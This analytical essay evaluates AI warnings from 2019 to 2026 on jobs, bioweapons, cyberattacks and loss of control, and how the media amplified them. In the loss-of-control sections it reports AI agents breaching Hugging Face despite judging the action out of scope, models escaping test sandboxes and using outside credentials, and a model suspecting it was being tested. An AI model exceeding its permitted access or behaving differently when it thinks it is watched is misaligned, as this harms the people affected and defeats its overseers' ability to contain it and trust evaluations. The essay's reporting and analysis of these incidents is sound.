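Goldman's economists expected AI to replace about 7% of US jobs and to assist the workers in 63%. The IMF's economists thought that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies would benefit from AI, while the other half might face lower wages and less hiring. News coverage often left out these distinctions. The BBC ran its story on the Goldman estimate under a headline about AI replacing the equivalent of 300 million jobs. That headline overstated the estimate, since that much work could be exposed to AI even if AI replaced far fewer people. Steady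 employment would refute the headline, but it would be little evidence of whether the exposure estimates were accurate.

### Amodei's warning and the missing office jobs

In May 2025, Dario Amodei gave the most specific warning about jobs from the head of a frontier lab. He warned about entry-level office jobs and unemployment of 10% to 20% within one to five years, so the period he allowed ends in May 2030.

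Some support for the warnings about jobs came in November 2026 from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. They found that the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from companies not hiring rather than from layoffs.

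Even if AI caused all of it, this is far less than Amodei described. 1.5 million people is just under 1% of the US labour force of about 170 million, while 10% unemployment would mean 17 million out of work. Entry-level hiring hasn't collapsed either. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, and it had barely changed across the broader economy.

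The size of the gap also depends on the trend used for comparison. The main white-collar sectors added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Compared with that trend, less than three years without growth would leave a gap of 1.5 million jobs, even if the number of jobs never fell.

It is harder to say how much of the gap AI caused. Employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month. Employers could hardly have replaced many office workers with it in the following weeks, so something else probably started the decline. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a huge hiring boom during the pandemic. AI may still be part of the reason hiring didn't recover. Output in these sectors kept growing while employment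 fell, which would happen if AI let fewer people do more work, but also if companies had hired more people than they needed and then let the number shrink.

Comparing jobs at the same employer is a better test of whether AI is reducing opportunities for young workers, because interest rates and business conditions affect the whole company. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford did this with payroll records. They reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. This doesn't rule out other causes, since companies had also overhired in some of the most exposed occupations, such as programming.

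RAISE US is not a neutral party. Its partners include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and its co-founder Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, has warned of unemployment high enough to destabilise the country (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). The Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* page lists the November report with the subtitle "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", which presents AI as the cause more confidently than the researchers' caveats justify.

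Other forecasters expect upheaval without mass unemployment. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey study (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. About 11 million workers may still have to change occupation, and almost half of them may have no clear route into a growing one. If that forecast is right, Amodei was wrong about unemployment, but many workers would still have good reason to worry.

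Amodei suggested that the damage could come within as little as one year, and after 18 months it is far smaller than he described. The period he warned about has more than three years left, and hiring could fall much faster as AI improves.

### Verdicts

| Warning | Source | Deadline | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information, magnified by AI, will gravely challenge democracy | World Economic Forum, drawing on a survey of experts | January 2026 | Few known deepfakes in 2024 and no demonstrated effect on results | Overstated about AI |
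| AI persuasion is a significant concern for the next election | Altman, head of a frontier lab | November 2024 | Counts of deepfakes don't measure it | Too vague to score |
| AI threatens democracy itself | Marcus, a critic of the labs | None | Widespread use in 2026 ads, effect unknown | Too strong for 2024, otherwise open |
| AI will have little effect on results but will worsen debate and harassment | Turing Institute, a national research body | None | Close to what happened in 2024 | Sound |
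| AI will outdo radiologists, so stop training them | Hinton, a professor who also worked for Google | 2021 | Record number of training places in 2025 | Wrong about the date and the job |
| AI exposes the equivalent of 300 million jobs, or 40% of jobs | Goldman Sachs, a bank, and the IMF, an international lender | None for job losses | Employers have adopted AI without mass unemployment | Reasonable, but often misreported as predicted losses |
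| AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | Amodei, head of a frontier lab | May 2030 | 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, cause disputed | Open, but far from true so far |

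## Warnings of 2023 and 2024 about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

Lab leaders were vague about elections, but one warned the US Senate about biological weapons and gave a timeframe. Lab leaders also warned about cyberattacks and about AI systems that people can't control. These warnings are harder to check than warnings about lost jobs, because the worst of these harms are rare and attackers hide what they do. The fairest method is to quote each warning, note any deadline, and check what models could do by then separately from what anyone did with them.

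### A dated warning about biology

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted AI's risks by how soon they would arrive. He most wanted senators to focus on the risks two to three years away, above all the misuse of biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could supply the specialist knowledge that an attacker can't find in textbooks or on Google. The models of 2023 supplied some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that, without safeguards, models would "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years. He said this could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale attack.

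His testimony is dated 25 July 2023, so the period ended in July 2026. He warned about what people would be able to do, without predicting an attack. He put no number on "substantial" and said the warning applied only if there were no safeguards. That condition is missing from the spoken version quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* also omits it, and gives only the earlier date, "in as little as two years".

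Amodei based the extrapolation on computing. He told the senators that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly six- to twentyfold a year, or between 32-fold and 8,000-fold over two to three years. Even the low figure made much more capable models likely. But the warning about a wider range of attackers depended on how much computing a model needs before it can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker, which couldn't be determined from these rates.

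### The first trials

In January 2024 two organisations published studies of uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task. RAND, an American research organisation, had 15 groups of three people play attackers and plan a biological attack. Every group had internet access, and some also had a chatbot. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh (2024) thought this conclusion might be too strong, because the groups had only written plans.

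OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. It found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. With the model's help, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25.

Both studies are good evidence against any claim in early 2024 that chatbots had already made biological attacks much easier. They don't refute Amodei's warning, because he had told the Senate that the models of 2023 were unreliable and had warned about those of 2025 and 2026.

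### Stricter safeguards in 2025

In 2025, the labs began to act as if the danger had arrived. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any earlier model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological and similar weapons. In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high risk level for biology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI raised its risk rating later that year, which most volunteers in the AI Digest survey had thought unlikely.

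A model can reach that level by giving people with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course, enough extra help to create a weapon. A company may raise a rating because it can't rule the danger out, so the rating reflects the company's caution as well as the model's ability. Epoch AI therefore read too much into OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.2 when it treated the rating as a sign that the model had met this standard. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) places the company's 2025 models "well below the threshold" for helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic's safeguards that year were mostly meant to stop novices.

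### Two opposite mistakes by experts

Outside experts have been wrong about biology in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports on a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. Most of them thought AI would not match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

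The experts' median estimate was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

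*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on how much AI models help novices at a laboratory bench, which a test of troubleshooting doesn't show. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through a series of biology tasks with almost no guidance. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The others had only the internet.

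Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. But more people in the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, when each step is counted separately. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. So few people finished that the results are compatible with AI making success about two and a half times as likely, and also with AI cutting the chance by three-quarters.

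Most forecasters expected a much larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI would finish, compared with 12% of those without. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, at 40% and 30%.

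Experts had therefore underestimated what models knew and overestimated what beginners could do with that knowledge. Amodei's testimony has the same weakness, because it describes the attacker's problem as missing knowledge when attackers also need skill and practice.

The survey by Parry and colleagues is also a reason to distrust the 1.5%. They carried it out after o3 had matched the virologists, so if the earlier experts had been right about how much that test mattered, the median estimate for 2028 should have been about 1.5%. It was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% once respondents had seen the trial's results. The comparison is rough, because the respondents were different people and the second survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. But the experts in the first study probably gave the test too much weight.

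Newer evidence suggests that AI helps more, at least with tasks done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of digital tasks. It suggests that people with some university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. In a trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, trained biologists scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it on a planning exercise, though none of their plans was fully workable. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best, so its results don't establish what a novice could do today.

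### Misuse so far

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more capable in order to study them. Scientists also do such work for legitimate reasons. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned the accounts but did not claim the researchers meant harm.

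Anthropic concluded that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat from people using Claude. It was more concerned that researchers linked to hostile states routinely got around its access controls. These researchers are skilled and have laboratories, whereas the 2023 warning was mainly about giving such abilities to people who lacked them.

No one is publicly known to have carried out a biological attack with AI's help. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), an article that urges stronger defences, treats effective AI-enabled weapons as still to come. But here too, a few years without a disaster are weak evidence about the level of risk. Three years without a large human-caused epidemic would be 99.1% likely at a yearly risk of 0.3%, and 95.6% likely at 1.5%.

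Critics have a stronger argument about dates. Bettelheim and Owens describe a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so "within two to three years". Amodei had given the same interval in 2023. The 70% includes both people who thought the risk had already risen and people who expected it to rise, so it doesn't show how many thought the increase was still to come. But if experts still expect most of the danger to come in two to three years, Amodei's 2023 estimate was too early.

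Amodei was right that models would quickly acquire expert knowledge. His warning about attackers was premature, since the evidence doesn't show that many more people could carry out an attack by July 2026. By then, the labs had also added the safeguards that he said would reduce the risk.

### Cyberattacks from 2024 to 2026

Amodei said less about cybersecurity in his testimony. He suspected that misuse like that in biology "may be possible" there too, and he included cybersecurity among the fields where people might misuse AI "on a grand scale" within two to three years.

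Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a more precise warning. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It expected the more sophisticated uses to be limited to groups with plenty of money, expertise and data. The next month, OpenAI reported that hackers linked to several governments had used its models but gained little they couldn't get from other tools.

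By 2026 AI was doing much of the work in real attacks. Anthropic describes operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and in most of them AI ran the attack or carried out parts of it directly. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Criminals who appeared to belong to the ShinyHunters collective stole over a terabyte of data from one technology provider. Another affiliate of the collective broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work in that campaign, although people generally still chose the targets.

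Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The cases it describes now include lone individuals, so the sophisticated uses soon spread beyond well-funded groups.

These cases are much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because they have real victims. But they can't show how much harm AI has added, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and extortion gangs were stealing data on a large scale before they had AI. None of the cases amounts to mass destruction. The intruders at one energy company claimed they could control the electric car chargers in customers' homes, but Anthropic doesn't report that they used this control to cause damage. The warnings that AI would make cyberattacks easier and faster have come true, though predictions of a catastrophe by now were premature.

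### GPT-2, a model held back in 2019

Labs have sometimes withheld a model because of what people might do with it, and critics have called this publicity. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs of English. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version, citing the risk that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

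The warning was too strong, at least for GPT-2. The delay probably didn't prevent the widespread misuse that was feared, because that misuse still didn't come once anyone could download the full model for free. Two recent graduates had also published a copy of similar size in August 2019, three months before OpenAI finished its release.

OpenAI had hedged its warning, however. The company called the staged release an experiment and wrote that it wasn't sure the decision was right. The precaution delayed public access to a model with few practical uses by nine months, and a low probability of harm could justify so small a loss. Much of the exaggeration came from people who remembered the model simply as "too dangerous to release".

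### Claude Mythos Preview, a model held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organisations got access first so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Critics again suspected a publicity stunt, since calling a product too powerful for ordinary customers is also effective advertising.

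Restricting access to a model may be both sensible and good publicity, but outside tests can show whether Anthropic exaggerated the model's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and measures whether models can break into them without human help. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network, so Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable was true.

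April's alarm seems mild compared with the institute's next results. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the institute's most difficult simulated network in every run they completed. Institute staff had hardened the network and had not planted any way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical".

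The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company might notice the intruder and lock it out. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Still, the institute has no product to sell, and within eight months models had progressed from its small network to its hardest one.

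It is harder to say whether restricting Mythos Preview prevented any harm. Anthropic's September report found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models, as one would expect if the restrictions worked. But the criminals in the report committed their crimes with weaker Claude models that anyone could buy. Some would surely have used a stronger model if they could, though nobody can say how much more they would have stolen.

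Anthropic had much stronger evidence for its 2026 warning about Mythos Preview than OpenAI had for its 2019 warning about GPT-2, though the two are often cited as examples of the same trick. OpenAI was guessing about how people would use fluent text, and no outside body had measured the danger. In 2026 a government institute could test the ability that worried Anthropic, and thieves were already using less capable models to break into companies. Anyone who dismissed the Mythos Preview warning because the GPT-2 warning had failed would have been wrong about what Mythos Preview could do.

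### The letter and the statement of 2023

The warnings about loss of control are far less specific. In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, called for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. The signers included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. No frontier lab announced such a pause, and the six months passed without a disaster.

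That doesn't count against the letter, because it didn't predict a disaster in that time. It phrased its most serious warnings as questions, such as whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". A question can alarm readers as much as a prediction, but nobody can prove it false. The letter did make one factual claim about the present, that labs were building systems that even their creators could not "understand, predict, or reliably control".

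Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, which ranked the risk "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and the lab heads signed it. The statement is a judgment about priorities and gives no probability or date. Amodei has separately put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Axios, also without a date.

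Amodei's Senate testimony was milder than the statement he had just signed. He described existential risk as the extreme end of a range of control problems, called the long-term risks "at least potentially real", and admitted that they were abstract and distant. He gave a date only for the danger from biology, so the claim that he predicted AI would escape human control by now confuses that danger with loss of control.

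### Which parts people can test

Losing control of AI would take several steps, some of which are already visible. Developers would have to be unable to predict or fully control what their models do. A model would have to act outside its instructions and get past the barriers around it. People would then have to fail repeatedly to stop it, until they no longer could.

The first of these, the letter's claim about understanding and control, describes existing AI. It was correct in 2023 and still is. AI developers train a model on huge amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, compared building a model to growing something. Axios reports that every frontier lab now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing.

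The second happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in an attempt to complete a coding test. One agent wrote in its reasoning that such an attack was "outside intended scope", but it continued because the task seemed impossible and other agents were doing the same. The agents left so much evidence that outside investigators had to hand much of the analysis to other AI systems, which the investigators described as often unreliable. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to improve security.

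This incident supports the milder part of the warnings. Amodei had told the Senate that people might find AI harder to control as it gained autonomy, and OpenAI, a leading lab, failed to keep its own agents inside a test. The incident is hard to explain as marketing, since it embarrassed OpenAI and delayed its work. But the agents were trying to finish an assignment, and nothing suggests that they were seeking power or trying to resist their developers. People discovered the breach and intervened. The incident shows that containment can fail, but it doesn't show whether people would permanently lose control if a far more capable system got out.

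The third step hasn't happened and may never happen. Researchers can look for warning signs, such as models that hide their actions from the people monitoring them, but they can't test how humanity would fare against a superintelligent system before one exists.

### Anthropic's low rating for Mythos 5.2

Labs don't always report growing danger. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic had tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

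Anthropic would not have published that if it had wanted only to frighten people. But it also had a commercial reason to reassure customers about a new product, and the rating is open to question. Suspicion of being in a test appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that an early version considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one of the institute's alignment tests. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in actual use, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model harder to predict.

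A low rate can also produce many incidents if people use a model enough. Suppose an agent met 100 situations like those in Anthropic's test, with a 3.1% chance of crossing the line in each. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one breach would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.031)^{100} \approx 96\%$$

Most real systems are better protected than the weakened sandbox, so this isn't an estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 breaks out in practice. It does explain how a lab can honestly call a model low-risk and still expect some of its agents to misbehave. Neither the rating nor the breach at Hugging Face is much evidence about extinction. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that developers can reduce one kind of misbehaviour, at least in tests, and it counts against any warning that loss of control is inevitable.

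### The warnings sorted

The table lists the parts of a warning separately where they have turned out differently. It includes GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, which fall outside 2023 and 2024, for comparison.

| Warning | Date | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models will supply the expert knowledge that biological attackers lack (Amodei) | July 2023 | July 2026 | Models matched leading virologists on a test by April 2025 | Largely borne out |
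| AI will make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging (National Cyber Security Centre) | January 2024 | January 2026 | Spies and criminals run attacks largely with AI; total added harm unknown | Borne out in direction |
| Even their creators can't reliably control AI models (pause letter) | March 2023 | None, a claim about the present | OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during a test in July 2026 | Borne out |
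| Mythos Preview is unusually good at attacking software (Anthropic) | April 2026 | None, a claim about the present | A government institute confirmed its ability, and later models went further | Borne out |
| Many more people will be able to carry out a biological attack (Amodei) | July 2023 | July 2026 | AI didn't help more novices finish laboratory work in 2025; no known attack | Early |
| People may misuse AI for cyberattacks on a grand scale (Amodei) | July 2023 | July 2026 | Large thefts of data, but no known catastrophe | Early |
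| People will use GPT-2 to deceive and abuse others on a large scale (OpenAI) | February 2019 | None | No strong evidence of misuse by the full release, and no flood afterwards | Overstated, though hedged |
| AI could cause human extinction (2023 statement) | May 2023 | None | No system yet capable of it | Still untestable |

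## How companies, the press and social media spread warnings

A careful warning can become overstated before most people hear it. For example, the BBC ran a headline about AI replacing jobs that Goldman Sachs had described only as exposed to AI. Companies, journalists and social media users can all gain attention by passing on the most alarming version. Some critics say the companies' warnings were advertising from the start.

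### The argument that fear sells AI

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's advertised power and so helps to advertise it. For example, someone who warns that an app can control its users' minds is repeating what the app's maker would most like advertisers to believe. The news site Vice applied the idea to AI in a podcast with Vinsel, and said people tell you stories of technological ruin "when they're selling something".

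Criti-hype explains how critics can unintentionally help a company, but it applies only if the advertised power isn't real. It largely fits GPT-2 but not Claude Mythos Preview, because a government institute confirmed that model's skill at breaking into networks.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why excitement about AGI has lasted so long. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" survives because it rests on a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which nobody can check now. AGI is also vague enough that investors can attach almost any hope to it, whereas a product with one purpose, such as insulin, either works or doesn't.

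The paper is theoretical and draws on statements by leading figures in AGI, so it doesn't measure whether those statements brought in money. Predictions about the distant future are hard to check even when they are true, so a distant date alone isn't a sign of hype. The theory fits warnings of extinction better than forecasts of capability, many of which were for dates that have already passed.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, connects the warnings to the companies' plans to sell shares. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. Serazio adds that such a warning also implies AI can handle ordinary office tasks such as email. A warning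 can therefore be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it.

Serazio's own study of more than seventy AI commercials, which found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, points to a limit on this argument. The companies' television ads promote AI for help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If fear persuaded ordinary customers to use AI, companies would presumably put more of it in their paid advertising.

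Warnings may attract investors. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* argues that talk of AI taking people's jobs is a pitch to investors, governments and businesses that buy software. It also recalls that Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime "there will be great companies". Marcus claims that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" every time someone says AI will kill everyone. Investment did grow along with the warnings, but nobody has separated the warnings' effect from that of AI's growing abilities and the labs' growing revenue, which would have attracted investors anyway.

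In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, a paper on AI vocabulary in general, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) describe "glosslighting", their term for using a familiar word in a narrow technical sense while benefiting from its broader associations. "Alignment", for example, suggests moral harmony between AI and humanity, but researchers often measure it by narrower standards, such as how well a model's answers match human raters' preferences. If a critic objects to the broad meaning, the speaker can claim to have meant the narrow one. LaCroix and colleagues stress that such language can work as hype even when the speaker is sincere.

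### What a sincere company would do differently

A company may issue the same warnings whether it believes them or is using them as advertising, so its conduct is better evidence of sincerity than its words. A sincere company should be willing to delay products, admit embarrassing failures and support rules that limit its own work. Its leaders should also sound at least as worried in private as they do in public.

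The evidence on the last point comes mostly from insiders. Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation thread that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear when they talk to colleagues. If the warnings were only marketing, one would expect them to sound more alarmed in public than in private. This is one person's account, though the employees who spoke to Axios that autumn also described serious fear inside the companies.

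The companies have accepted some setbacks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. OpenAI also stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August, according to *They’re playing with our lives* (The Straits Times, 2026), and it delayed its Astra model. These pauses were short, but they are some evidence that the warnings are more than advertising, because a company that stops work in a close race risks falling behind. Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 is weaker evidence of sincerity, because its own staff could still benefit from using the model.

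Other conduct fits either explanation. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models, arguing that pausing alone would leave the industry to less cautious rivals. A critic can fairly reply that Anthropic dropped the pledge just as keeping it might have become expensive, but a company that sincerely feared its rivals might have done the same. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. That would set each lab back less than stopping alone, and it might protect the leading labs from newcomers.

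Warnings have also made enemies for the labs. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, has argued for both by pointing out that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. A company that meant its warnings as advertising would probably not want to give a legislator such a good argument for suspending its business. The Pentagon also blacklisted Anthropic after Amodei refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic was hurt by keeping a safety policy, though the policy had little to do with extinction.

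By 2026 OpenAI was asking for calmer discussion of AI. Someone had attacked Altman's house with a petrol bomb, and police said the man charged was carrying an anti-AI document. After the attack, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He criticised "doomers" and said OpenAI needed to do much better at explaining AI's benefits. Gizmodo objected to hearing this from a company whose chief executive had spent years warning of catastrophe, and concluded that executives had themselves been doomers when it suited them.

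That is a reasonable complaint about consistency. But if OpenAI wanted less alarm in 2026, alarm was no longer good for its business, at least with the public. Anyone who calls the warnings marketing then has to explain why Hubinger and others at the labs kept giving them while both companies were preparing to sell shares. It is plausible that warnings have sometimes helped to sell AI, but the labs' behaviour doesn't fit well with the claim that they are *only* a sales tactic.

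### What news coverage emphasises

Companies had a strong influence on AI news long before the recent warnings. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, published in 2018, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Elon Musk alone appeared in 12% of the articles, according to New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*.

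The study is good evidence that British journalists relied on companies to tell them what AI could do. But the coverage it describes was mostly positive, and it predates ChatGPT by four years, so it can't show that the press later exaggerated the danger.

Media coverage of AI focused more on danger after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to find "frames", the types of situation that particular words suggest. For example, "risk", "harm" and "safe" all suggest a risky situation. The share of AI articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% before the release to 44.8% afterwards. Warnings and references to unspecified "AI risks" both became much more common.

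This method can count a sentence that has little to do with dangerous AI. Only about 48% of the passages describing a risky situation mentioned AI as part of it. The increase of seven percentage points also doesn't show exaggeration, because some extra concern was reasonable when a powerful new technology had just reached the public.

Two later studies by the same team looked at which dangers the news mentions. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o find and summarise the harms in each article, which produced 47,731 summaries. Existential risks made up about 7% of the harms, and societal risks about half.

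The other study gives more detail about the United States. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted harms from six countries into seven categories, again with GPT-4o, whose labels closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 300. These were the shares for four of the categories among US articles that reported some harm:

| Type of harm | Share of US articles |
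|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 37.3% |
| Deliberate misuse | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |
| Safety failures and limitations of AI systems | 20.0% |

The last category includes extinction but also ordinary failures, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. Articles about extinction must therefore have made up less than 20%. When covering this category, right-leaning outlets tended to write about mass harm and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about unreliable systems.

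These results count against the idea that fear of extinction crowded other harms out of the news, at least up to October 2024. But the two studies drew on the same news database and period, so they aren't independent evidence. The researchers couldn't retrieve most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls. They also weighted all articles equally, so a front-page story about extinction counted no more than a short item about a biased hiring tool. Neither study covers September 2026, when one researcher's resignation became world news.

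### How a most likely year turns into a prediction

The scenario *AI 2027* shows how news coverage can leave out a forecast's uncertainty. A headline can include the year in the title but has no room for the probabilities of other years, and a scenario told month by month reads like a prediction even if its authors call it one possibility among many. When they later changed their dates, journalists could easily describe the change as a postponement of doomsday.

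A most likely year can also move when little else has changed. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances that some milestone will first be reached in each year, and then revises them slightly:

| Year | First forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 14% |
| 2028 | 15% | 21% |
| 2029 | 12% | 12% |
| Later or never | 48% | 48% |

The most likely year for the milestone moves from 2027 to 2028, but the median stays in 2029. Under both forecasts, 2029 is the first year in which the total chance of having reached the milestone passes half, and the chance by the end of that year is still 52%. A journalist who knew only the most likely year would report a one-year delay.

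The median forecasts behind *AI 2027* moved later during 2025, so reports of a delay had a factual basis. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that a leading expert, Daniel Kokotajlo, had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. But the revised estimates were mainly about when AI would automate coding and research, and humanity dies in only one of the scenario's two endings. A story that merges automation with extinction makes a forecast about software sound like a predicted date for human extinction. It also makes the forecaster look foolish when the date changes, although good forecasters should change their forecasts in response to new evidence.

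### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had spent about three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He was at OpenAI for most of that time and joined Anthropic in 2026. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected AI systems to soon be able to "hack anything" and gain real power and resources.

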